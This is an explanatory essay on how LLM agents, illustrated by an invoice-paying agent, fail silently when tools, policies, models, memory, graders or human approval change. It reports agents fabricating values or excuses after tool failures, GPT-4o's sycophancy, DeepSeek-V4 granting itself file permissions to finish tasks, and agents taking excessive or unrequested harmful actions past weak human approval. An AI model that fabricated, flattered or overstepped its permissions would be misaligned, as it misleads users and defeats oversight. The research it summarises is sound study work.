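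Some software changes alter a program's results without causing an error message. One update to the programming language Python made its function for adding numbers more accurate, so new totals could differ slightly from those already stored in a ledger. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes to widely used software. In one part of the study, three models rewrote whole programs to cope with such changes. Of the wrong programs that ran without errors, 52 to 71 percent passed a test on typical inputs, depending on the model.

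GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, wrote few wrong programs, but its errors were the hardest to catch. When the researchers added one unusual test case based on the release notes, 48 percent of its wrong programs still passed, compared with about 11 percent for each of the other two models.

A policy change can also make an agent worse without anyone noticing. When the invoice company changed its rule on part deliveries, one overlooked note in the agent's memory could have made it keep sending a single supplier's short deliveries to the clerk.

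### A supplier gets a new code

Suppose the company renumbers its suppliers, and the furniture supplier's code changes from 1184 to 20417. The agent looks up deliveries by supplier code, and a note in its memory still has the old code. An invoice then arrives for twelve chairs, totaling $2,340, but only ten have been delivered. The company pays only for what has arrived, so the correct payment is $1,950.

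A program with the rule "IF the delivery record matches the invoice, THEN pay" would find no record and pay nothing, and the supplier would soon ask for its money. But a rule that no longer matches can do more harm than that. A program that paid every invoice unless it found a record of missing goods would pay the full $2,340. The laboratory's new code for the thyroid test similarly caused extra alerts rather than missing ones.

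What the agent does may depend on how the delivery tool responds to the old code:

| Tool's response | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An error: unknown supplier | The agent tells the clerk, or finds the new code by searching for the supplier's name and pays $1,950 | It treats the purchase order as proof of delivery and pays $2,340 |
| Success, but no deliveries | The same | It assumes that the delivery record is late and pays $2,340 |
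| Success, with the deliveries of another supplier that now has code 1184 | It notices that the supplier's name is wrong | It finds twelve chairs in the other supplier's record and pays $2,340 |

In each of the bad outcomes, the payment tool accepts the request because the amount is under the limit, and the log shows a completed invoice. The supplier receives $390 too much and may not mention it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, makes the general point that a successful tool call does not show that the agent completed the task correctly.

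### How often do agents notice?

Experiments suggest that agents nearly always notice a failure when the tool returns an error, but often miss a wrong value that looks right. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. An agent counted as noticing if its next message treated the result as a problem.

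The agents noticed 91.3 percent of explicit errors, including 91.2 percent of those caused by a renamed input. When the tool returned a believable wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60 percent too high or too low, they noticed it 58.8 percent of the time. But they reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs where the tool call succeeded. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the runs with wrong values, they actually noticed only about 44 percent of those values.

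Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested something closer to the problem of the supplier code. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a stock level, and made the tool return nothing usable. They classed an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's response could not support, or invented a reason for not giving one. Across 688 questions, 14.1 percent of the answers were dishonest, but the rate varied widely with the tool's response:

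| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error message | 0% |
| Success, but the response stopped before the value | 3.5% |
| Success, but an empty result | 8.1% |
| Success, but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Success, but an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success, but a garbled value | 23.3% |
| Success, but "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The highest rates probably overstate the risk to the invoice company, because some of the dishonest answers repeated the garbled or redacted text, which a payment tool would not accept as an amount.

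The model may also have lacked a clear alternative to answering. The researchers checked nine widely used agent frameworks, and none had instructions for what to do when a tool fails. When they required the model to state, before answering, whether the lookup had succeeded, dishonest answers fell to 0.87 percent.

Incomplete data is especially likely to mislead an agent. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults in files, databases and other tools. When the fault was meant to withhold part of the data, the agents confidently gave a wrong answer in 38.3 percent of runs. The fault left the data unchanged in about a quarter of those runs, so the rate was probably higher when data was actually missing. One agent that received only half of the rows reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

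The researchers then changed only the tool's response, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2 percent of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, compared with 16.0 percent when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable. Telling the agents never to make up values reduced fabrication overall but did not help with incomplete data, presumably because the agents had not noticed the gaps. An instruction to check every result made no difference in Kraishan's experiment either, though only one pair of models received it.

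The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent when agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than similar models without a reasoning stage. Part of the explanation may be that Kraishan counted only the faults an agent mentioned in its reply, so any it noticed only in its private reasoning would count as missed.

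For the supplier code, this evidence suggests that an agent would more often report or work around an error or an empty result than invent a delivery. If code 1184 now belongs to another supplier, a bad outcome may be about as likely as a good one. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a separate benchmark, where recovery was 37 percent lower after failures without an error message than after explicit errors.

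These experiments did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't settle the question for those models. Better performance also did not always mean less fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5 percent of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed almost as many tasks correctly, did so in 19.0 percent.

Repetition might help the agent notice a problem. The experiments looked at single tasks, but a new supplier code would affect every invoice from that supplier. If the agent noticed 44 percent of wrong values and each invoice were independent, it would miss five in a row only about 6 percent of the time. The clerk would then hear about the problem far sooner than the hospital learned of its missing thyroid alerts. But the invoices would not be independent, because the same model would read almost the same text each time and might well repeat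 its mistake.

Successful adaptation can also hide a fault. If the agent finds the new code and pays $1,950 without telling anyone, nobody corrects the old note, and the same approach may fail later when two suppliers have similar names. The agent may also adapt in a way the company would not want. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 completed 9.7 percent of tasks when it lacked permission to read a file, but 81.9 percent when it could change the permission itself.

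### Changes by the AI developer

A company that rents its model also depends on the AI developer's updates and computers. When the developer retires a model, the company can plan the replacement around a deadline. The seven changes below instead reached users as routine updates or as faults, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

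| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24–29 April 2025 | OpenAI updated GPT-4o | ChatGPT became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger |
| 5 August – 4 September 2025 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | Worse answers, for 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
| 25 August – 2 September 2025 | Some Claude servers had a wrong setting | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, and obvious errors in code |
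| Late August – 12 September 2025 | New code for choosing the next word exposed an old bug | Claude sometimes skipped the likeliest word |
| 4 March – 7 April 2026 | Claude Code's default effort fell from high to medium | Users found it less intelligent |
| 26 March – 10 April 2026 | A bug repeatedly deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16–20 April 2026 | Claude Code received an instruction to write shorter texts | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

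Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. The decline had not shown up in its evaluations, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many messages misrouted because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

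The history of the word-selection bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers added a workaround for a fault that occasionally excluded the most likely next word. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. A company takes a similar risk when it deletes an old line from an agent's instructions without knowing everything the line does.

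The changes in spring 2026 affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, so a company that had built its invoice agent with the kit could have had trouble even though the underlying model was the same. The changes did not affect companies that sent requests directly to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic had told users about the lower effort setting, but most kept it even after the company made it easier to change. The company also spent several weeks testing the instruction to write shorter texts and saw no decline. Engineers found the 3 percent drop only later, when they used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that an executive at the chip maker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

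The new version of GPT-4o did better than the old one in tests and with early users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. A sycophantic invoice agent might accept a supplier's excuse for a higher price too readily, and the supplier would have no reason to complain.

User complaints helped expose the problems in all three episodes. OpenAI and Anthropic hear from very large numbers of users, but only a few people at the invoice company see the agent's work. A fault affecting 0.8 percent of its invoices would affect eight a week, and the agent would probably still handle most of those eight correctly. The developers' faults lasted days or weeks, while the hospital's alerts were missing for years. But these are only the faults that somebody found and the companies chose to describe.

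### Errors in the agent's memory

An agent that saves notes can turn one mistake into many. Suppose the invoice agent cannot find the chairs under the old supplier code, pays anyway, and saves a note that the purchase order is enough proof of delivery for this supplier. Next time, it retrieves the note and skips the search. Each payment adds another record that seems to support the note, so a clerk who looks through past cases may mistake the practice for company policy.

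Even a low error rate can leave an agent with a lot of wrong notes. If it saves 20 notes a week and 2 percent are wrong, it will have about 21 wrong notes after a year unless somebody removes them. The damage depends on how often the agent retrieves them. A wrong note about a supplier that invoices once a year does little harm, but one about a supplier that invoices weekly could affect 52 payments a year.

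*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, lists memory and the build-up of errors over long tasks among the main weaknesses of current systems. In Devanathan and colleagues' test of customer-support agents, the agents followed a retired note and sent requests to the wrong team when the current rule was missing.

In March 2026, a bug made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning while it was working. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it when choosing the next step. To save users money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it on every later turn. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind that step disappeared.

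Claude Code kept running without reporting an error, but in Anthropic's description it did so "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

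An invoice agent with this bug might find that a supplier has billed twice for the same freight, then lose that conclusion before the payment step. It would still have the invoice and the delivery record, which each look normal alone.

### A different mix of invoices

An agent's results can get worse even if it handles each type of case as well as before. Suppose the invoice agent makes mistakes on 2 percent of domestic invoices and 15 percent of foreign ones. When the company tested it, 5 percent of the invoices were foreign. If the company then starts buying more from abroad and that share rises to 30 percent, the agent's overall error rate rises from about 2.7 percent to 5.9 percent.

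| | At testing | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic invoices a week | 950 | 700 |
| Foreign invoices a week | 50 | 300 |
| Expected mistakes on domestic invoices | 19 | 14 |
| Expected mistakes on foreign invoices | 7.5 | 45 |
| Total | 26.5 | 59 |

The number of mistakes more than doubles, but a fixed set of test invoices would give the same score as before, because 95 percent of those invoices would still be domestic. Nobody has made an error that an engineer could trace, and each purchase from abroad was an ordinary business decision.

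When OpenAI reviewed its GPT-4o update, it found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. The company had not made this use a primary focus. Sycophancy probably does more harm in a conversation about a user's health or marriage than in one about a spreadsheet, so the change in use made the same behaviour more serious. OpenAI gave no figures for the change, and the update had also altered the model, so the case does not show how much harm the change in use caused by itself.

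An agent's success can also change the mix of cases it gets. If it does well on simple invoices, managers may start sending it disputed ones that used to go to the clerk.

### A grader with a different standard

Many companies use a second LLM to score an agent's work, because people cannot read every case. The grader's standard can change when its developer updates the model, when somebody rewrites its instructions, or when it receives different information about each case. The agent's scores may then change when its work has not, or stay the same when its work has become worse.

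Different LLMs can apply the same instructions differently. When Kaynar and colleagues had two Claude models sort 216 runs into detailed types of failure, the models agreed on only 67 percent. They agreed on 94 percent when they were given the correct answers and only had to class each result as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. If a company replaced one grader with the other, its figures for each type of failure would therefore probably change a lot, but its count of correct answers would change little.

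An LLM can also be a poor judge of whether an answer is true. In an early version of their work, the same researchers asked an LLM to block fabricated answers. Of the 118 answers it blocked, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

Sethi and colleagues had a related problem with their LLM grader, which marked some answers as dishonest because the agent had said its tool could not provide the information. A person checked ten of these cases in which the tool really could not provide it, and disagreed with the grader on all ten.

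If a developer uses the scores in training, a new standard can change the model itself. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses with several signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

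A change in the grader could completely hide a decline in the invoice company's agent. Suppose the agent's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent in the same month that the grader's developer updates its model. If the grader caught 90 percent of errors before the update and catches 45 percent after it, the reported error rate stays at 1.8 percent.

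## How do people work around automated systems?

People tend to work around a system that gives advice by ignoring it, but when a system takes actions, they tend to work around it by approving whatever it proposes. A workaround is a way of getting a job done by bypassing, ignoring or misusing a system. Most workarounds save time and do no harm, so the few dangerous ones are hard to pick out.

### Correct results that did not fit the job

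One of the main reasons for building R1 was to add missing parts to customers' orders. But in July 1980 a manager at one of Digital's assembly plants mentioned that this made R1 less helpful. About 20 percent of orders arrived incomplete. The plant assembled what it could and meanwhile asked whether the customer wanted the missing parts added or the leftover parts shipped as spares. Technicians could not work from R1's diagrams because they showed a complete computer that the customer had not yet agreed to buy.

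McDermott recalled that the complaint came as something of a shock. Having R1 make a second pass through incomplete orders solved the problem, and took less than a month of one person's time to implement. Digital might never have learned of the problem from its report form, because the plants used the form for configurations they believed were wrong, and these configurations were correct.

Nokia's project planners moved tasks around by hand because they wanted more flexibility than the automatic schedule gave them, which only made the project as short as possible. Nurminen and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the goals of a complex plan in advance. For example, the shortest schedule might depend on an engineer who is about to go on leave. Users of DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges, usually started from a complete earlier configuration and changed it bit by bit.

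How much control people wanted depended on how much they knew. Experts wanted to understand a result and adjust it before they accepted it. Ordinary users, such as the bank staff who assessed farm loans with MATIAS, relied on the results "more or less blindly" and were less interested in the reasons, or less able to judge them. This works while the results are correct, but such users are unlikely to notice if the results get worse.

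Salespeople had more freedom to avoid a system they disliked. Digital designed its sales tool, XSEL, to ask about a customer's needs, choose the main components and pass this outline to R1 to complete. In a description of a book about the project, posted on the bookseller Powell's website, the publisher calls XSEL one of the first successful large expert systems and highlights its users' part in the design. But the publisher has an interest in a success story and does not say how many salespeople used XSEL or how often.

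Involving users in development does not help much if the developers ignore their complaints. McGraw Hill's *CompuSys*, a textbook case about a large computer company, describes an expert system called Config that was meant to help salespeople avoid configuration errors before quoting a price. Salespeople who tried a prototype in the winter of 1981–82 complained that it was slow, hard to use and separate from their usual quoting system.

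The engineers did not connect the two systems until 1985, and even then salespeople took longer to prepare a quote with Config than without it. Avoiding Config saved a salesperson time immediately, whereas a configuration error would cause trouble later and only on some orders. Three financial analyses between 1982 and 1987 valued the project at $41 million to $56 million, presumably assuming that salespeople would use Config. It was still not widely used by 1990, and a new vice president ended the project in 1992. Many expert systems in Gill's survey also disappeared partly because users did not accept them.

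### Why doctors dismiss most warnings

Hospitals have much better figures on ignored advice, because their software can record each time a clinician dismisses, or overrides, a warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of alerts at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The system produced 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between drugs. Doctors had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to continue with the prescription, and they did so for 88.2 percent of the alerts.

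Most of these overrides were sensible. The hospital's pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of them and recommended a change in only 453 cases, or 3.2 percent.

Half of the alerts were about two drugs that prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding if a patient takes both. The software looked for interacting drugs in the seven days before and after each new prescription. If a doctor stopped one of these drugs on Monday and started the other on Tuesday, the alert appeared even though the patient would never take them together. The reason doctors gave most often was that the drugs did not overlap. Nearly a third of the alerts were about combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors often replied to these that the patient's heart tracing was normal or that they were already monitoring it.

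However, the pharmacists found 88 cases in which a doctor had overridden the blood-clot alert and the patient did have prescriptions for both drugs. The doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88, which suggests that they had not intended the combination. These were about 1 in 93 of the overrides the pharmacists reviewed for this alert. At that rate, a doctor who overrides the alert once a week would make this mistake about once every two years, after about 90 correct overrides.

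The override rate was also a poor guide to which alerts mattered:

| Combination of drugs | Alerts | Overridden by doctors | Reviewed overrides that led to a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor Xa inhibitor (which prevents clots) and another drug against clots | 16,859 | 92.4% | 1.1% |
| A drug and another that speeds up its breakdown | 342 | 92.4% | 17.8% |
| Valproic acid (for epilepsy) and a carbapenem antibiotic | 280 | 88.9% | 15.9% |
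| Certain statins and certain antibiotics | 1,287 | 86.6% | 12.6% |
| A live vaccine and a steroid | 112 | 70.5% | 0% |

Doctors overrode the first two alerts equally often, but pharmacists were 16 times as likely to recommend a change after an override of the second alert as after an override of the first. Some of these percentages come from few cases. For example, the pharmacists reviewed only 26 overrides of the vaccine alert. Even so, a hospital that switched off its most frequently overridden alerts would lose some useful ones.

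In a survey, 88 percent of 173 doctors rated the system at least moderately useful, and nearly half said an alert had led them to change a prescription in the previous three months. Asked about particular alerts, 56 doctors named the blood-clot alert the least useful and 53 named it the most useful. Only about one in ten of the hospital's doctors responded, so the survey may have missed those most tired of the alerts.

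Van De Sijpe and colleagues recommend setting a separate time window for each drug interaction and using more patient information, such as heart tracings. A shorter window for the blood-clot alert could remove many false warnings and still catch patients who had prescriptions for both drugs.

At Lille University Medical Center in France, pharmacists reviewed the alerts before doctors heard about them. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* (Robert, Cuvelier and colleagues, 2023) reports that pharmacists made a suggestion after 38.2 percent of 1,554 valid critical alerts, and doctors accepted 71.2 percent of these suggestions. The pharmacists could also take a ward's habits into account. For example, surgeons always refused one suggested drug change because they frequently reassessed whether the patient needed that type of drug at all.

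The Lille system produced about 208 alerts a month, while the Leuven system produced about 1,600 very severe ones, so each alert in Lille probably got more attention. The two hospitals also used different rules, and there is no way to tell how much of the difference was due to the pharmacists. The Lille arrangement gave the pharmacists more work, and about a fifth of all alerts were technically invalid, for instance because a doctor had already stopped the drug.

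### Approving without reading

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This is meant to keep a person in charge, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. On its own, this figure is as hard to interpret as Leuven's override rate, because most commands are safe. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user could read every request carefully, refuse all the dangerous ones and still approve more than 97 percent.

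Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6 percent of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful.

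An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the check alone. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check, and it published the comparison to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the check. But the testers' poor result does not depend on how good the check is.

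Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

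Many users had already reduced the number of approval requests on their own. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. For 5 percent of users, the rule covered every command. Another 43 percent had rules that allowed anything run through a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

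People who do read the requests may not learn much from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not included enough information; some reports fell into both groups. Since people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong, these numbers do not measure how risky automatic approval is in general.

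People who turn off approval requests can be supervising the agent in a different way. According to Blockchain News, an Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code let the agent work without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have stopped checking each step because they were watching the whole task.

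The rise may have causes other than growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, points out that the default settings required approval for every action. Part of the rise may therefore come from people changing the settings to what they preferred. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may be due to habit, tiredness or the need to keep working. People also can't interrupt an action that finishes too quickly. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a file, but a clerk would have little chance of stopping a payment that takes a second.

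Writing rules in advance did not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote their own permission rules blocked fewer of the agent's excessive actions than those who used a standard approval system. Some of their rules were "ask" rules, which sent the decision back to them each time. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the participants' own rules, they had approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran automatically.

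The volume of requests cannot fully explain this result, because these participants saw fewer requests about excessive actions than the others did. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

### Why people ignore advisers but wave agents through

Doctors responding to drug alerts and programmers responding to an agent's permission requests choose the answer that lets them get on with their work. The doctor has already chosen a drug and can keep to that choice by overriding the alert, while the programmer is waiting for the agent to finish and can keep it going by approving. Refusing a request takes more effort, and the agent may then look for another way to do the same thing.

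Ignoring an alert has a very different effect from approving an agent's command without reading it. A doctor who ignores an alert has still chosen the drug, just as before the hospital had the software. But if a user approves a command unread, no person has considered it. The log still shows a human approval, so a manager might believe that somebody checked the command.

The person who checks an agent's work often gets little benefit from checking it. Suppose the invoice company's agent makes recommendations on 200 difficult invoices a week, and a clerk must approve or reject each recommendation. Four of the 200, or 2%, are wrong.

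| | Checking properly | Approving without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Time per invoice | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Time per week | 10 hours | 33 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 4 | 0 |

If each mistake costs $390, proper checking saves the company $1,560 for about nine and a half hours of extra work, or roughly $165 an hour. This is worthwhile for the company, but the clerk has to find the hours and receives none of the money. If the clerk's manager mainly looks at how quickly the queue shrinks, the clerk has a strong reason to approve without reading.

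People pay more attention to a question when the answer affects what they want. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it begins a task, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan concerns the user's own task, and rejecting a bad one early can save hours. Many of these users were probably asking for a different approach rather than trying to prevent harm, so the higher rejection rate is not evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

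*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they relied heavily on users to approve their actions. Often the only alternative was a second LLM that reviewed the actions, and users had little or no control over how it did so.

### Which workarounds remove a safeguard?

When people work around a system and still do the job competently, the workaround is useful evidence that the system fits the job poorly. The plant staff who could not use R1's completed orders knew how to handle incomplete ones, and Nokia's planners could make a schedule themselves. The right response was to change the system or let people keep control. Forcing the plant to use R1's first set of diagrams would have meant building computers that customers had not agreed to buy.

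A workaround removes a safeguard when it cancels a check and nothing replaces it. If a programmer lets an agent run any Python script, and no other control limits what the script can do, a harmful command can run before anyone sees it. This permission is less dangerous inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent cannot reach anything important. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. The extra work gives users a reason to turn off permission requests instead.

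Many workarounds both expose a flaw in the system and create a risk. Leuven's overrides showed that the time window was too wide, but they also let through 88 double prescriptions. According to Anthropic, engineers at the software company Gusto were tired of permission requests, and this was pushing them to bypass the checks entirely. Bypassing the checks was dangerous, but the pressure to do so was also a sign that the requests were badly designed. Gusto moved to the automated check, which has since blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions. If Gusto had only forbidden the bypass, engineers could have gone on approving requests without reading them.

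Using unapproved tools can be mixed in the same way. Suppose the invoice agent cannot read scanned delivery notes, so the clerk uploads them to a chatbot through a personal account and types in the results. The company could learn from this that its staff need a tool for scans. But suppliers' details are going to an outside firm that has no contract with the company, and nobody has tested how accurately the chatbot reads the scans. If the company bans the chatbot without offering a replacement, the clerk may keep using it and stop mentioning it.

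Even a careful workaround can hide a fault from the people who could correct it. If a clerk fixes the freight charges that an agent always gets wrong for one supplier, but doesn't report the error, the payments will be right and the company's figures will look good. When the clerk goes on holiday, a replacement may approve the wrong charges without checking them.

An organisation can learn more from a workaround if people record why they used it. The reasons doctors typed at Leuven helped the researchers see that the time window was causing false alerts. A click on "approve" includes no reason, and the record is the same whether the user studied the request or never read it.

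## Where does the comparison with expert systems break down?

The history of expert systems helps predict how an LLM agent might fail when something around it changes, but it is a poor guide to how many agents companies will keep. Agents can handle cases nobody foresaw, and their models keep improving, so some of the old problems should be milder. Others could be worse, because agents act without waiting for approval and many companies rely on the same few models.

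### Two booms and three endings

Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the current one and asks what might come next. The comparison is based on what happened to expert systems once people understood their limits, and does not address debates about whether LLMs can reason.

Senator describes both expert systems and LLMs as ways of capturing knowledge. LLMs hold far more of it than any rule base did, but nobody has curated it and some of it is wrong.

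Far more money is going into AI today than went into expert systems. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. Prices roughly tripled in between, so the real increase was about 85-fold if the two figures cover similar spending. The hardware makers are also stronger. Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mostly to research laboratories, while today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world. A collapse like the Lisp machine's therefore looks less likely.

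Senator describes three ways a boom can end:

- Disillusionment follows when a technology cannot meet inflated expectations. Funding dries up, companies shut down their pilots, and researchers avoid the term "AI".
- Realism means that the bubble deflates slowly. People learn where the technology works and use it as one part of larger systems.
- Explosion means that the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s.

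Senator hopes for realism and thinks it far more likely than the extremes, but does not rule out explosion. Expert systems supposedly ended in disillusionment, which fits the companies that sold them. The outcome seems closer to realism if one follows the systems' methods, which Senator says databases and other ordinary software absorbed.

The paper also cites an MIT project's finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. That figure is not comparable with the two-thirds of expert systems that Gill found had fallen out of use, because most of those had already passed the pilot stage.

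### What can one earlier boom predict?

A forecaster can learn only a little from a single boom. Someone who knows nothing about booms might give each of Senator's three endings a one-third chance. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate chances from a few cases, an ending that has occurred n times in N earlier booms has a chance of (n + 1)/(N + 3) next time. After one boom, the ending that occurred therefore rises from one-third to one-half, and the other two fall to one-quarter each.

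| Earlier booms counted | Disillusionment | Realism | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Expert systems | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert systems, and the AI boom that ended in the 1970s | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Both of these and the internet | 50% | 17% | 33% |

The answer depends about as much on which booms are included as on what happened in them. The rule also treats all booms as equally relevant, and it is hard to say whether LLMs have more in common with expert systems or with the internet.

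There are many more records of individual systems than of booms, but these records are selective. Gill's survival rate came from systems already reported as successes, and the hospital malfunctions are the ones people found. These biases make it hard to estimate how often agents will fail or how long they will last.

These limits matter less for explaining how a failure happens. The amiodarone alert shows that a new drug code can suppress a warning for years, even if nobody knows how often this happens. The invoice agent also relies on codes that other departments control. A company can therefore prepare for this kind of failure without predicting how the boom will end.

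AI agents are also still improving, and forecasters have to allow for that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours at the time. By early March METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative.

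The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models. In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is close to Cotra's original number, but the tasks had changed, so it does not show whether the forecast was too low.

### Cases that nobody wrote a rule for

An expert system could apply only the knowledge that somebody had put into it. McDermott's experts could not list their exceptions on demand, and the engineers at Nokia found it hard to keep up with the rules for designing radio circuits. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no amount of effort would have solved this problem. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

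1. Suppose a complete set of human-readable rules could describe everything an LLM does.
2. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems have proved weaker than LLMs.
4. So no such set exists, and what LLMs can do beyond expert systems is what rules cannot express.

Cheng explains this with a story from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, about a butcher called Cook Ding. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone. That depth depends on the force of the last cut, which depends on the angle of his wrist a moment earlier. An IF-THEN rule needs separate conditions, but each of these conditions keeps changing with the others.

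The third step is the weak one because it draws a conclusion about every possible set of rules from the expert systems people actually built, which had at most thousands of rules. Cheng also goes too far in equating the valuable abilities with those that can't be written as rules. Checking that a company ordered, received and was billed for the same twelve chairs is valuable, and a short rule can do it.

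Agents differ from expert systems because LLMs have picked up a great deal of knowledge that knowledge engineers never managed to write down. R1 might have added a cabinet for a new multiplexer that needed no panel. An LLM agent with the product's description would probably notice that no panel was needed. The invoice agent could probably also make sense of an unusual layout or an unfamiliar word for freight. This weakens the prediction that agents will be as brittle as expert systems.

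An LLM's general knowledge does much less to weaken the prediction about upkeep. If a company begins paying for partial deliveries on 1 March, somebody still has to give the LLM the new policy, however much accounting its training covered.

Agents may be more likely to fail silently than expert systems were, because an agent usually produces something plausible where an expert system would have given no answer. If nobody can write down the knowledge behind an agent's answer, a specialist cannot review it in advance and has to test the agent to find gaps.

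### Longer tasks, but not yet acceptable work

An expert system improved only when somebody changed its rules. A company that rents a model can get a more capable agent by switching to a newer one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

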